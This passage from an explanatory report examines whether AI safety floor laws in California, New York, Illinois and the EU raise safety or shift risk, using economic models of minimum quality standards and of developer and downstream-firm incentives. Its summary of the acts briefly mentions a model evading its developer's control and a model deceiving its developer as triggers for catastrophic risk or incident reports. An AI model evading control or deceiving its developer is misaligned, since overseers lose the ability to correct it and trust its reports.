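# Do mandatory safety floors for AI developers raise overall safety or shift risk elsewhere?

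## What a safety floor is and how it can lower or move risk

A safety floor is a legal minimum that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) must meet to train, release or use a model. It is a type of what economists call a minimum quality standard, a law that keeps products or sellers below a set quality off the market, as building codes do for houses and medical boards do for doctors. Legislators began turning to safety floors for AI in 2023, mainly for frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted one. None of these laws covers every developer. A rule may make the developers it covers safer while work, customers or investment move to those it does not cover. Total risk may then fall by less than legislators hoped, or not at all.

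A safety floor makes it unlawful to fall below a set standard, even for a firm willing to pay to do so. Other instruments leave firms more freedom. Under liability, a developer may release what it likes and pays afterwards if someone proves that the model did harm, so a firm too small to pay for a catastrophe has little reason to fear being held liable for one. A tax on risk lets any firm carry on if it pays the tax. Certification gives buyers a public mark of quality, but sellers without the mark may still trade. A voluntary pledge binds only the firms that sign it, and only for as long as they choose to keep it. In practice, a floor with a small fine works much like a tax. Licensing, under which nobody may operate without prior approval, is the strictest way to enforce a floor.

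A legislature can set a safety floor on results, practices or disclosure. A floor on results bars any model whose risk exceeds a set level and lets the developer decide how to stay below it. This is the most direct approach, but it requires measuring the risk, which nobody can yet do well for rare catastrophes. A floor on practices requires specific steps, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. Inspectors can check whether developers take these steps, but the steps may do little for safety. A floor on disclosure requires developers only to publish what they do. Any safety benefit depends on how customers, investors, journalists and officials respond to what they read.

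California nearly adopted a floor on results in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a later bill, SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down completely, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The laws passed since then are mostly floors on disclosure.

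### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Three American states have acts that share much of their wording: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally SB 315. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. This compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and some risky models fall below it. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

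A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The acts define that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

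Smaller frontier developers have much lighter obligations. They must publish a short notice at each release on matters such as intended uses and languages, avoid making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Few events will qualify as incidents, because an event counts only once harm has occurred, unless it involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

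None of these duties sets a level of safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what a developer discloses. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) added in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that once a company has laid out its methods, the law obliges it to follow them. In effect, the state enforces commitments that each company chooses for itself, so two developers with very different frameworks can both comply. A developer may also loosen its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, a company that promises more exposes itself to greater liability.

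New York and Illinois add requirements to this common core. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing but is much weaker, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no safety test for refusing it. By mid-November 2026, registration had opened and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul has also said that the state could require safeguards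 such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The present act may give little support for such a rule, because the only new duties its rulemaking clause mentions are to report and publish.

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Its act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Every year from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it, give that auditor access to its unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with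 the act and its own framework, and whether its internal controls are sound, but does not have to assess whether the framework is strict enough.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three acts together as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold on other grounds, such as the number of business users. Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, under which each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead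 only where a model meets them. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a floor on results, although the company initially decides where to set it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law. It also found that the most demanding American bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

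| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
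| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly | Not mandatory |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

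A million-dollar fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The three state acts reserve these fines for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report an incident but faces no such fine if it fails to do so.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge rather than a mandatory floor. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the companies meet these dates, voluntary audits will begin a year before the Illinois mandate. A company that misses the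 deadlines would break its promise to the White House but would not violate any statute, and companies that never signed have no obligations under the accord.

### Four claims about floors

Supporters hold that floors reward careful firms by removing the advantage of careless ones. Safety takes money and time, and customers cannot easily see it, so a firm that spends on it loses ground to one that does not. Anthropic, which already published its own framework, wrote to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that without SB 53, competition might push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. With the law in place, Anthropic argued, rivals could compete on equal terms.

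Critics think the same facts show that safety floors protect incumbents. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On this view, an established company welcomes a rule it already meets because compliance costs take up a larger share of a newcomer's revenue. Those who suspect this effect, called entrenchment, can point out that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS recalls. California's legislators tried to meet the objection by exempting smaller companies. Late amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and the Legislature declared its intent to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

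Because of that exemption, critics also argue that floors push risky work to developers the rules do not cover. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that "small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example. Newsom had made a similar argument in his veto of SB 1047. The California Legislature partly conceded the point in a formal finding that smaller companies' models may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, add to the concern because a developer's controls do not carry over to downloaded copies.

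This complaint confuses a gap in coverage with an effect of the rule. If an uncovered developer would have built the same risky model anyway, the law fails to reduce the risk but does not increase it. Leakage is the part of a rule's safety gain that is lost because the rule causes activity to move to uncovered developers or grow among them. Only leakage counts against having a floor, while a gap in coverage is a reason to extend it.

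The remaining claim is that firms meet the letter of a safety floor while the actual risk hardly changes. Some New York legislators have written bills based on this assumption. Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) that would make frameworks meet minimum standards "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", which the act does not currently require. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have outside verifiers check each developer against its framework every year and identify where the framework is too vague to check. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom warned that the public could get a "false sense of security", although he was more concerned about the bill's narrow scope than about superficial compliance.

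These claims can all be true of different firms or different rules, but some of them are in tension. A rule that costs nothing to follow gives nobody a reason to leave, so people who call the present laws empty should expect little leakage from them. The bad case is a rule that is expensive to follow and achieves little. A floor can also fail even if nothing moves elsewhere. A downstream firm, which adapts another developer's general model for a particular use, may relax its own precautions because the law has raised the developer's. If it relaxes them far enough, the final product ends up less safe than it would have been with no floor.

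### How much movement cancels the gain

Leakage, the risk added when activity moves to uncovered developers, can offset some or all of a floor's benefit. In a made-up example, covered developers carry on 80 units of activity with an expected harm of 10 each, and uncovered developers carry on 20 units with an expected harm of 20 each. Total risk is 80 × 10 + 20 × 20 = 1,200. A floor then cuts the covered risk to 6 per unit. If no activity moves, the total falls to 880, a gain of 320. Each unit that moves has its expected harm rise from 6 to 20, which reduces the gain by 14. If 10 units move, leakage is 140, or 44% of the gain. The whole gain disappears only if about 23 units move, which is 29% of covered activity.

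In general the share of covered activity that has to move is

(r − s) / (u − s),

where r is the covered risk before the floor, s is the covered risk after it, and u is the risk among the uncovered. The sizes of the two groups drop out. If uncovered developers are no riskier than the covered ones used to be, so that u equals r, the share is 100% and partial movement can never undo the gain. If their risk is 40 instead of 20, a move of 12% is enough.

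If compliance is hollow and the floor brings covered risk down only to 9, the gain is 80. Each unit that moves gives back 11, so the gain is canceled once about 7 units, or 9% of covered activity, have moved. New activity among uncovered developers cancels the gain faster because each unit adds its full risk of 20. Only 4 new units are enough, compared with 16 under the substantial floor. The claims about substance and leakage are therefore linked, because a floor that reduces risk less also takes less movement to offset.

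Adding up harm unit by unit works for fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause alone. If five careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing one, a careless developer has a 10% chance, and their failures are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5 × 0.90, or about 18.6%. A floor that halves the risk of the five careful developers but doesn't affect the careless one lowers the total to 14.4%. A floor that only lowers the careless developer's risk to 2% brings the total down to 11.4%. If the careless developer's risk stayed at 10%, the total could not fall below that even if the other five became perfectly safe.

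Leakage can undo the gain here too, even if it involves few firms. If the floor pushed enough talent or business from the careful developers to the careless one to raise that developer's risk from 10% to about 14.5%, total risk would return to its original level. One additional uncovered developer with a 5% risk would have the same effect. For this sort of harm, then, a law's value depends more on whether it binds the most dangerous developers than on how many it covers.

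Economic theory can show which of these quantities decide the outcome and when a floor helps or backfires, but not how large the quantities are. Controlled experiments can establish cause by changing one rule at a time, but they usually study volunteers playing for small sums instead of companies. Natural experiments compare people or places where a rule changed with others where it did not. They capture real firms and real movement, but nearly all come from outside AI, in industries where one product seldom puts everybody at risk.

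## Economic theory of minimum quality standards

Economists modeled minimum quality standards decades before anyone proposed one for AI. In their models, a floor's effect on careful sellers depends largely on whether buyers can judge quality. A floor tends to help careful sellers when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, but a mild floor usually costs those sellers money when buyers can tell the difference.

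### When buyers cannot see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which only sellers can tell good cars from bad, so both sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, so owners of good cars keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

A hypothetical market illustrates how hidden quality can stop all trade and how a minimum standard can prevent this. Sellers' goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 1. A good of quality q is worth q to its seller and 1.5q to a buyer, so every sale would be worth making. But buyers can't observe quality, so they will pay only 1.5 times the average on offer. With every seller in the market, the average is 0.5 and the price is 0.75, so sellers with quality above 0.75 leave. The average then drops to 0.375 and the price to about 0.56, which drives out more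 sellers, and this continues until nobody trades. If the law bars every seller below 1/3, the average is 2/3, buyers will pay 1, and all the remaining sellers stay.

The floor raises the gains from trade from zero to 0.222. If buyers could see each seller's quality, the gains would be 0.25, because the bottom third of sellers, whom the floor excludes, also had something worth buying. A floor that is too high loses much more of these gains, and at 0.8 only 0.09 remains.

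Hayne Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that this decline in quality is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers. A floor raises welfare in some of these markets, but it is not generally the best remedy. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog that works through Leland's equations, conditions favor a floor when buyers care a great deal about quality differences, demand responds little to price, and better quality is cheap to provide. Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better, but assumed it was too expensive in the market for doctors.

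In the same example, every seller above the floor receives a price of 1, so a seller of quality 0.9 gains 0.1, while one that barely passes gains 0.67. Under certification, the better seller could charge 1.35 and gain 0.45. A floor therefore rewards careful firms when quality is hidden, as Anthropic argued in support of SB 53, but it gives a larger gain to those that barely comply.

Leland also found that a profession or industry that sets its own floor is likely to set it too high. A higher floor leaves fewer sellers, so the remaining members can charge more, and they have no reason to weigh the loss to customers who can no longer afford the service. This worry applies more to a standard that established firms write for everyone than to the American AI acts, under which each developer writes a framework that binds only itself.

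Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, accepted that lemons markets are a general problem but rejected the conclusion that licensing always helps. Leland had assumed that better sellers give up more by staying in the market, as when a gifted doctor could earn more elsewhere. Metzger examined the opposite case, in which better sellers have lower costs. A falling price then drives out the worst sellers first, and a floor may only reduce supply. His conclusions were also mixed for rules about inputs, such as compulsory education for a profession, and most AI safety floors are rules of this kind.

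Reputation can partly substitute for a minimum quality standard. In Carl Shapiro's model, good sellers charge more than their costs, and they avoid cutting quality because they would lose that premium. Even the best floor in this model bars some products that people would like to buy. Reputation works poorly when buyers cannot trace a product to its maker, as with many fruits and vegetables, because each producer then bears only part of the damage from its own bad goods. McQuade, Salant and Winfree found in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (2009) that minimum standards improve welfare in that setting. AI developers mostly sell under their own names, so this argument would apply to them mainly if an accident at one company turned the public against all of them.

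### When buyers can see quality

In *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, Uri Ronnen (1991) modeled two firms that choose the quality of their products, at a fixed cost that rises with quality, and then compete on price. Buyers can see the quality of each product. If both products were equally good, buyers would treat them as interchangeable, and the firms would undercut each other until neither made a profit. One firm therefore chooses high quality and the other low, which lets both charge higher prices.

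A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve its product, which brings it closer to its higher-quality rival and intensifies price competition. The rival already meets the standard, but it raises its own quality to restore part of the gap. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and Ronnen found that every buyer is better off.

A numerical version shows the size of these effects. Buyers' taste for quality, t, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A buyer gets t × s − p from a product of quality s at price p, and nothing from going without. Quality s costs a firm s²/2 however much it sells, and each unit costs nothing to make. If h is the high quality and l the low one, the firms settle on these prices:

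high firm: 2h(h − l) / (4h − l)

low firm: l(h − l) / (4h − l)

*Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (Kuhn, 2000) derives a more general pair of formulas that reduce to these. Both prices shrink to zero as the quality gap h − l closes. A share 2h / (4h − l) of people buy the better product, and half as many buy the other. Each firm chooses the quality that maximizes its profit given its rival's choice. The resulting qualities are 0.253 and 0.048, which match the figures in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006).

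| | No floor | Floor of 0.06 | Floor of 0.096 | Floor of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.250 |
| Low firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.096 | leaves |
| High firm's price | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Share of people who buy | 78.7% | 79.7% | 82.5% | 50% |
| High firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0225 | 0.0160 | 0.0313 |
| Low firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | about 0 | none |
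| Buyers' surplus | 0.0432 | 0.0466 | 0.0581 | 0.0313 |
| Total surplus | 0.0692 | 0.0706 | 0.0741 | 0.0625 |

A floor of 0.06 costs the high-quality firm 8% of its profit, even though its product was already four times as good as the law requires. Buyers gain more than the two firms lose. In Ronnen's general result, the low-quality firm gains from a mild floor because the law commits it to a higher quality and the high-quality firm responds by raising its own quality. In this example the gain is tiny and disappears before the floor reaches 0.049.

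As the floor rises, the careful firm's profit keeps falling until its rival leaves the market. At a floor of 0.096, its profit is a third lower than with no floor. At 0.10, the low-quality firm would lose money even with its best response, so it leaves, and the careful firm's profit roughly doubles to 0.031. The remaining firm no longer has to differentiate itself from a rival, and it sets its quality at 0.25, slightly below its level with no floor. It also raises its price, and half the population does not buy the product. In this model, a careful firm therefore has a reason to oppose a floor unless it is high enough to force out its rival, in which case the firm has a reason to support it.

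A regulator who aimed for a floor of 0.096 and overshot by 4% would get the smallest total surplus in the table instead of the largest. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, thought it unlikely that an agency would know firms' costs well enough to choose the ideal level. Ronnen's analysis does not predict this drop because, as Rouviere and Soubeyran note, it does not consider firms entering or leaving the market.

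A high-quality firm may also be able to hasten its rival's exit. At a floor of 0.096, both firms can survive if the high-quality firm chooses a quality of 0.264. If it commits to 0.25 instead, the two products are closer in quality, so the low-quality firm would face a loss and leaves the market to its rival. In this example, the tactic works only for floors between about 0.095 and 0.096. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, showed more generally that a floor can make such predation possible.

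### Where the result breaks down

Ronnen's result depends on price competition. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, instead models firms that choose how much to sell and let the market set the price. In that model, a mild floor always lowers total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that competition in quantities is gentler, so firms have less need to make their products differ in quality, and a floor has less excess difference to remove. Both firms lose profit, and some people stop buying.

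In Pezzino's figures, when firms compete on price, each rise of 0.01 in a mild floor adds about 0.0028 to buyers' surplus and takes 0.0016 from the high-quality firm. When they compete on quantity, buyers gain only 0.0010 and the high-quality firm loses 0.0014. Quantity competition may sometimes fit AI developers, since their sales depend on computing capacity that they must build or rent in advance. But both firms still raise their quality in Valletti's model, so someone who judges a floor by product safety rather than total surplus would still count it as a success.

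Even the conclusion about welfare can change if firms collude. Napel and Oldehaver found that a floor can make a cartel harder to sustain under quantity competition, and that this benefit can outweigh the welfare losses Valletti found.

The case for floors is weaker with three firms than with two. In Carlo Scarpa's 1998 model, which Pezzino reproduces, three firms compete on price and a floor forces the lowest-quality firm to improve. The middle firm then raises its quality to stay distinct from the lowest, which brings it closer to the top firm. Offering the highest quality becomes less profitable, so the top firm lowers its quality. All three firms lose profit, and the average quality that people buy falls. Pezzino called this effect "perverse", and serious for products such as fire alarms.

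The top firm's cut is small, however. When the floor rises by 0.001, about a tenth of the lowest firm's original quality, the top firm reduces its quality by 0.00006, or 0.02%. About three quarters of the fall in average quality would occur even if the top firm changed nothing, because new customers buy the cheaper products and a few existing customers switch down from the best one. Pezzino also found that a higher floor raises average quality if the three firms compete in quantities. In that case, the middle firm cuts its quality and the top firm raises its own.

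In Garella's model, the careful firm may cut its quality even when there are only two firms, if products also differ in kind, as they do when some people prefer one brand. The floor improves the rival's product, which draws away some of the careful firm's customers, and investment in quality earns less when fewer customers benefit from it. If brand preference has a strength of 1 in Garella's units, the careful firm lowers its quality by one unit for every eight units the floor adds to its rival's. People who already bought the better product end up worse off, which never happens in Ronnen's model.

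*Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a high-quality firm that commits to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard. The regulator responds with a weaker standard, and welfare falls. The leader benefits because, as the table above shows, it loses money each time the standard is tightened and its rival survives. Lutz and colleagues concluded that corporate self-regulation may do less good than it appears to. The American AI acts fit this pattern in one respect, because they wrote into law practices that leading developers had already adopted. This is weak evidence that the developers acted strategically, since legislators may have copied existing practices because they were easier to pass.

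Puller (2006) modeled firms that decide how much to innovate partly to influence the rules that follow. A firm may hold back a safer technology because it fears the regulator will then require it, which Puller calls the "ratchet" effect. Or it may be eager to develop the technology because a tougher rule would hurt its competitors more.

This reasoning assumes that firms obey the floor. According to *Minimum quality standard regulation*, a later paper on the same kind of model, earlier work assumed perfect compliance, although about 20% of American child care centers break rules such as limits on group size. If the low-quality firm in the example ignored the floor, its rival would face no new competition, and neither product would improve.

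### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explained how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule burdens competitors enough to raise the market price by more than the firm's own extra cost. This is safer than a price war, in which the predator loses money at first and may never recover it. Rivals with higher costs sell less right away, and the firm can profit even if they stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman gave mandatory product standards as an example, writing that a standard that excludes rivals may be "virtually costless to the predator".

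Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when established firms gain. Prices depend on marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, while the burden on a firm depends on its average cost. If all firms respond equally to price, a rule that leaves demand unchanged raises the price by

average rise in marginal cost / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity),

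where the average weights firms by market share and each elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to price.

Suppose established firms have 60% of the market, and a rule raises their costs by $2 a unit and their smaller rivals' costs by $10. The average increase is 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $10 = $5.20. If buyers and sellers respond equally to price, the price rises by $2.60, so established firms make 60 cents more on each unit. If buyers respond three times as strongly as sellers, the price rises by only $1.30, and established firms lose 70 cents a unit. The rule is therefore more likely to entrench established firms when customers have few alternatives and so respond less to price.

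Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law is fixed, because a safety framework or an audit costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has. A fixed cost doesn't raise prices directly, because it adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, but it can determine whether a firm enters the market or stays in it. Salop and colleagues observe that a potential entrant considers its average cost, which includes fixed costs, when deciding whether to enter. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, identify conditions under which a firm profits by raising its competitors' fixed costs.

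The American acts largely prevent this by exempting smaller developers from most duties. A growing company would not face the full cost until the year after it crossed the revenue threshold.

The same regulation can help consumers and enrich established firms, as Salop and colleagues stress, so evidence that these firms profit from a rule does not show that the rule is bad. They suggest the more limited test of whether the rule could plausibly have raised rivals' costs enough to benefit established firms. If it could not, a desire for protection from competition does not explain the rule, though this does not prove that the rule serves the public.

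### Harm to people outside the market

These models count gains and losses to buyers and sellers only, but much of the risk from AI falls on other people, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. The high-quality firm in Ronnen's model raises its quality because some buyers will pay for the difference. If customers placed no value on protecting outsiders, firms that cared only about profit would do no more than the law required.

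Kuhn models an intermediate case in which buyers care somewhat about quality but also get a basic benefit unrelated to it, as a driver benefits from a car apart from its safety features. If the basic benefit is large and quality makes each unit more expensive to produce, the lower-quality firm can be more profitable. A floor then reduces total welfare and both firms' profits, and it also reduces buyers' surplus if they care little enough about quality. AI may resemble this case, since customers choose a model mainly for its abilities. However, Kuhn's measure of welfare excludes benefits to third parties, which would be the main reason for a safety floor.

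Ronnen thought that benefits to outsiders would strengthen the case for floors, and gave safety products as the example. This makes sense for smoke alarms, because each extra one sold also helps protect the neighbors. But each extra unit of a polluting product does some damage. Moraga and Padrón (1998), in *The adverse effects of environmental policy in green markets*, found that a limit on emissions makes each product cleaner but can raise total pollution, because it also increases sales. AI models are more like the polluting product, because they can do harm each time someone uses them.

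In the two-firm example, a floor can raise or lower total harm to outsiders. If each unit sold does harm equal to 1 minus its quality, a floor of 0.06 raises total harm from 0.642 to 0.645, because the additional sales slightly outweigh the improvement in each product. If the harm is instead 0.5 minus quality, the same improvement removes a larger share of it, and the floor lowers the total from 0.248 to 0.247. The floor raises total harm only when a unit of zero quality would do more than about 0.63 in harm.

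The floor of 0.10 that drives out the low firm affects outsiders very differently from buyers. With a starting harm of 1, total harm falls by 42%, to 0.375, because far fewer people use the product. That holds only if the people who stop buying go without. If they all switched to a free product that the floor doesn't cover, with a quality of zero, total harm would rise to 0.662, more than with no floor.

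## Models of AI developers, their customers and the regulator

Many AI products involve two companies, one that develops a general model and another that uses it in a product, such as software for summarizing doctors' notes. Both decide how much to spend on safety, and a floor on one changes the other's incentives. The standard models of minimum quality leave out this interaction because they have a single firm making each product.

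Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled the two makers as players in a game. A regulator first announces a floor for one or both of them. The developer then does an amount d of safety work, and the downstream firm adds an amount a, so the finished product has a safety level of d + a. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. If the developer's share is k, the profits are

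developer: k × r × (d + a) − c₀ × d²

downstream firm: (1 − k) × r × (d + a) − c₁ × a²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each firm's work. Because the costs are squared, each further unit costs more than the last. A firm that expects a loss stays out, and then neither firm earns anything.

### How a weak floor can backfire

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split revenue evenly. The downstream firm then earns 0.5 from each extra unit of safety, at a marginal cost of 2a, so it chooses a = 0.25 however much safety the developer has provided. The developer also chooses 0.25, for the same reason. The product's safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

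Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and puts the duty on the downstream firm alone. The existing product already passes at 0.50, but the law lets the developer shift its share of the work to the downstream firm. Without the law, the downstream firm would still have added only 0.25 if the developer had done less. With the law, it must make up the difference or leave the market. The developer therefore does nothing, and its profit rises to 0.245. The downstream firm does all the work and earns 0.0049, barely enough to stay in the market. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, which still complies with the law.

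The loss is small here only because the floor is close to the old safety level. A developer that does no safety work earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 once the floor exceeds 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 reduces the product's safety by almost a quarter. Floors below 0.375 have no effect.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of revenue, some floor just below the unregulated safety level will backfire. As the floor approaches that level, the revenue that the developer gives up shrinks toward zero, but its saving doesn't, because it can cut its work to the minimum that keeps the downstream firm in business. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of revenue grows. In the example, only floors from 0.45 to 0.50 backfire when the developer gets 20% of revenue, but the range starts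 at about 0.30 when it gets 80%.

The firms might agree on a new revenue split once they know the law. In Laufer and colleagues' version of the 0.49 example, the firms choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer takes 87.75% of the revenue and does 0.245 of the work, almost as much as before, but the product still ends up at 0.49. Renegotiation under this bargaining rule does narrow the range of floors that backfire to those above about 0.44.

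In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that a floor can still reduce safety if the market already rewards some investment in each and work on one does not make the other much more expensive. If customers pay nothing for safety, it starts at zero, so a floor cannot lower it. They also found that weak floors on both firms can backfire, but that a floor on the developer alone never does. The American acts regulate developers, so they avoid this danger. The result is about incentives, and Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

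### Floors as a commitment device

Stronger floors can make both firms richer. The table shows the same example, with an even split that the firms cannot renegotiate.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer's work | Downstream firm's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
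| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without rules, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but collects only half of the revenue from it, so it does too little. The two firms would earn the most together if each did 0.5 units of safety work. A promise to do so would not hold, because once the developer had done its 0.5, the downstream firm could do only 0.25 units and earn 0.313 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn only 0.125, and because it foresees this, it also does only 0.25 units.

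Safety floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the finished product prevent reneging. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises by a third. Laufer and colleagues call such a floor a commitment device, meaning that each firm accepts a limit on its own choices because the same law requires the other firm to do its part.

Floors of this kind exist for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, according to the paper's second theorem. The regulator sets the developer's floor a small amount e above the safety level the developer would have chosen anyway, and the finished product's floor 2e above the level it would have had. Each firm then pays for e more safety work but receives its share of the revenue from 2e more safety. In the example, each gains 0.5e − e². The gain is largest at e = 0.25, where the floors are 0.5 and 1, and falls to zero at e = 0.5, where they are 0.75 and 1.5.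 If the floors went above 1 and 2, both firms would lose money and the product would disappear.

A floor of 1 on the finished product alone would also double safety, but the developer would do just enough of the work to keep the downstream firm in business and would take all the profit. In this case, adding the floor on the developer makes the product no safer but splits the work and the profit evenly between the two firms.

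Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may ask for regulation partly because they need a way to commit to safety work. That is a more innocent motive than raising rivals' costs. But the firms could also write a minimum level of safety work into their contract, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that simple revenue sharing is not the best contract in their setting. A law would add the most where the firms cannot check or enforce each other's promises but a regulator can.

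### A model in which floors do not backfire

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no backfiring in a model where one developer supplies several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies using a chatbot that lowers their costs but sometimes blunders, perhaps by giving unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking. The agency bears the cost of a blunder, and training the chatbot on more safety data makes blunders rarer. The developer invests in safety first, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then decide how much safety work to add, and compete for customers.

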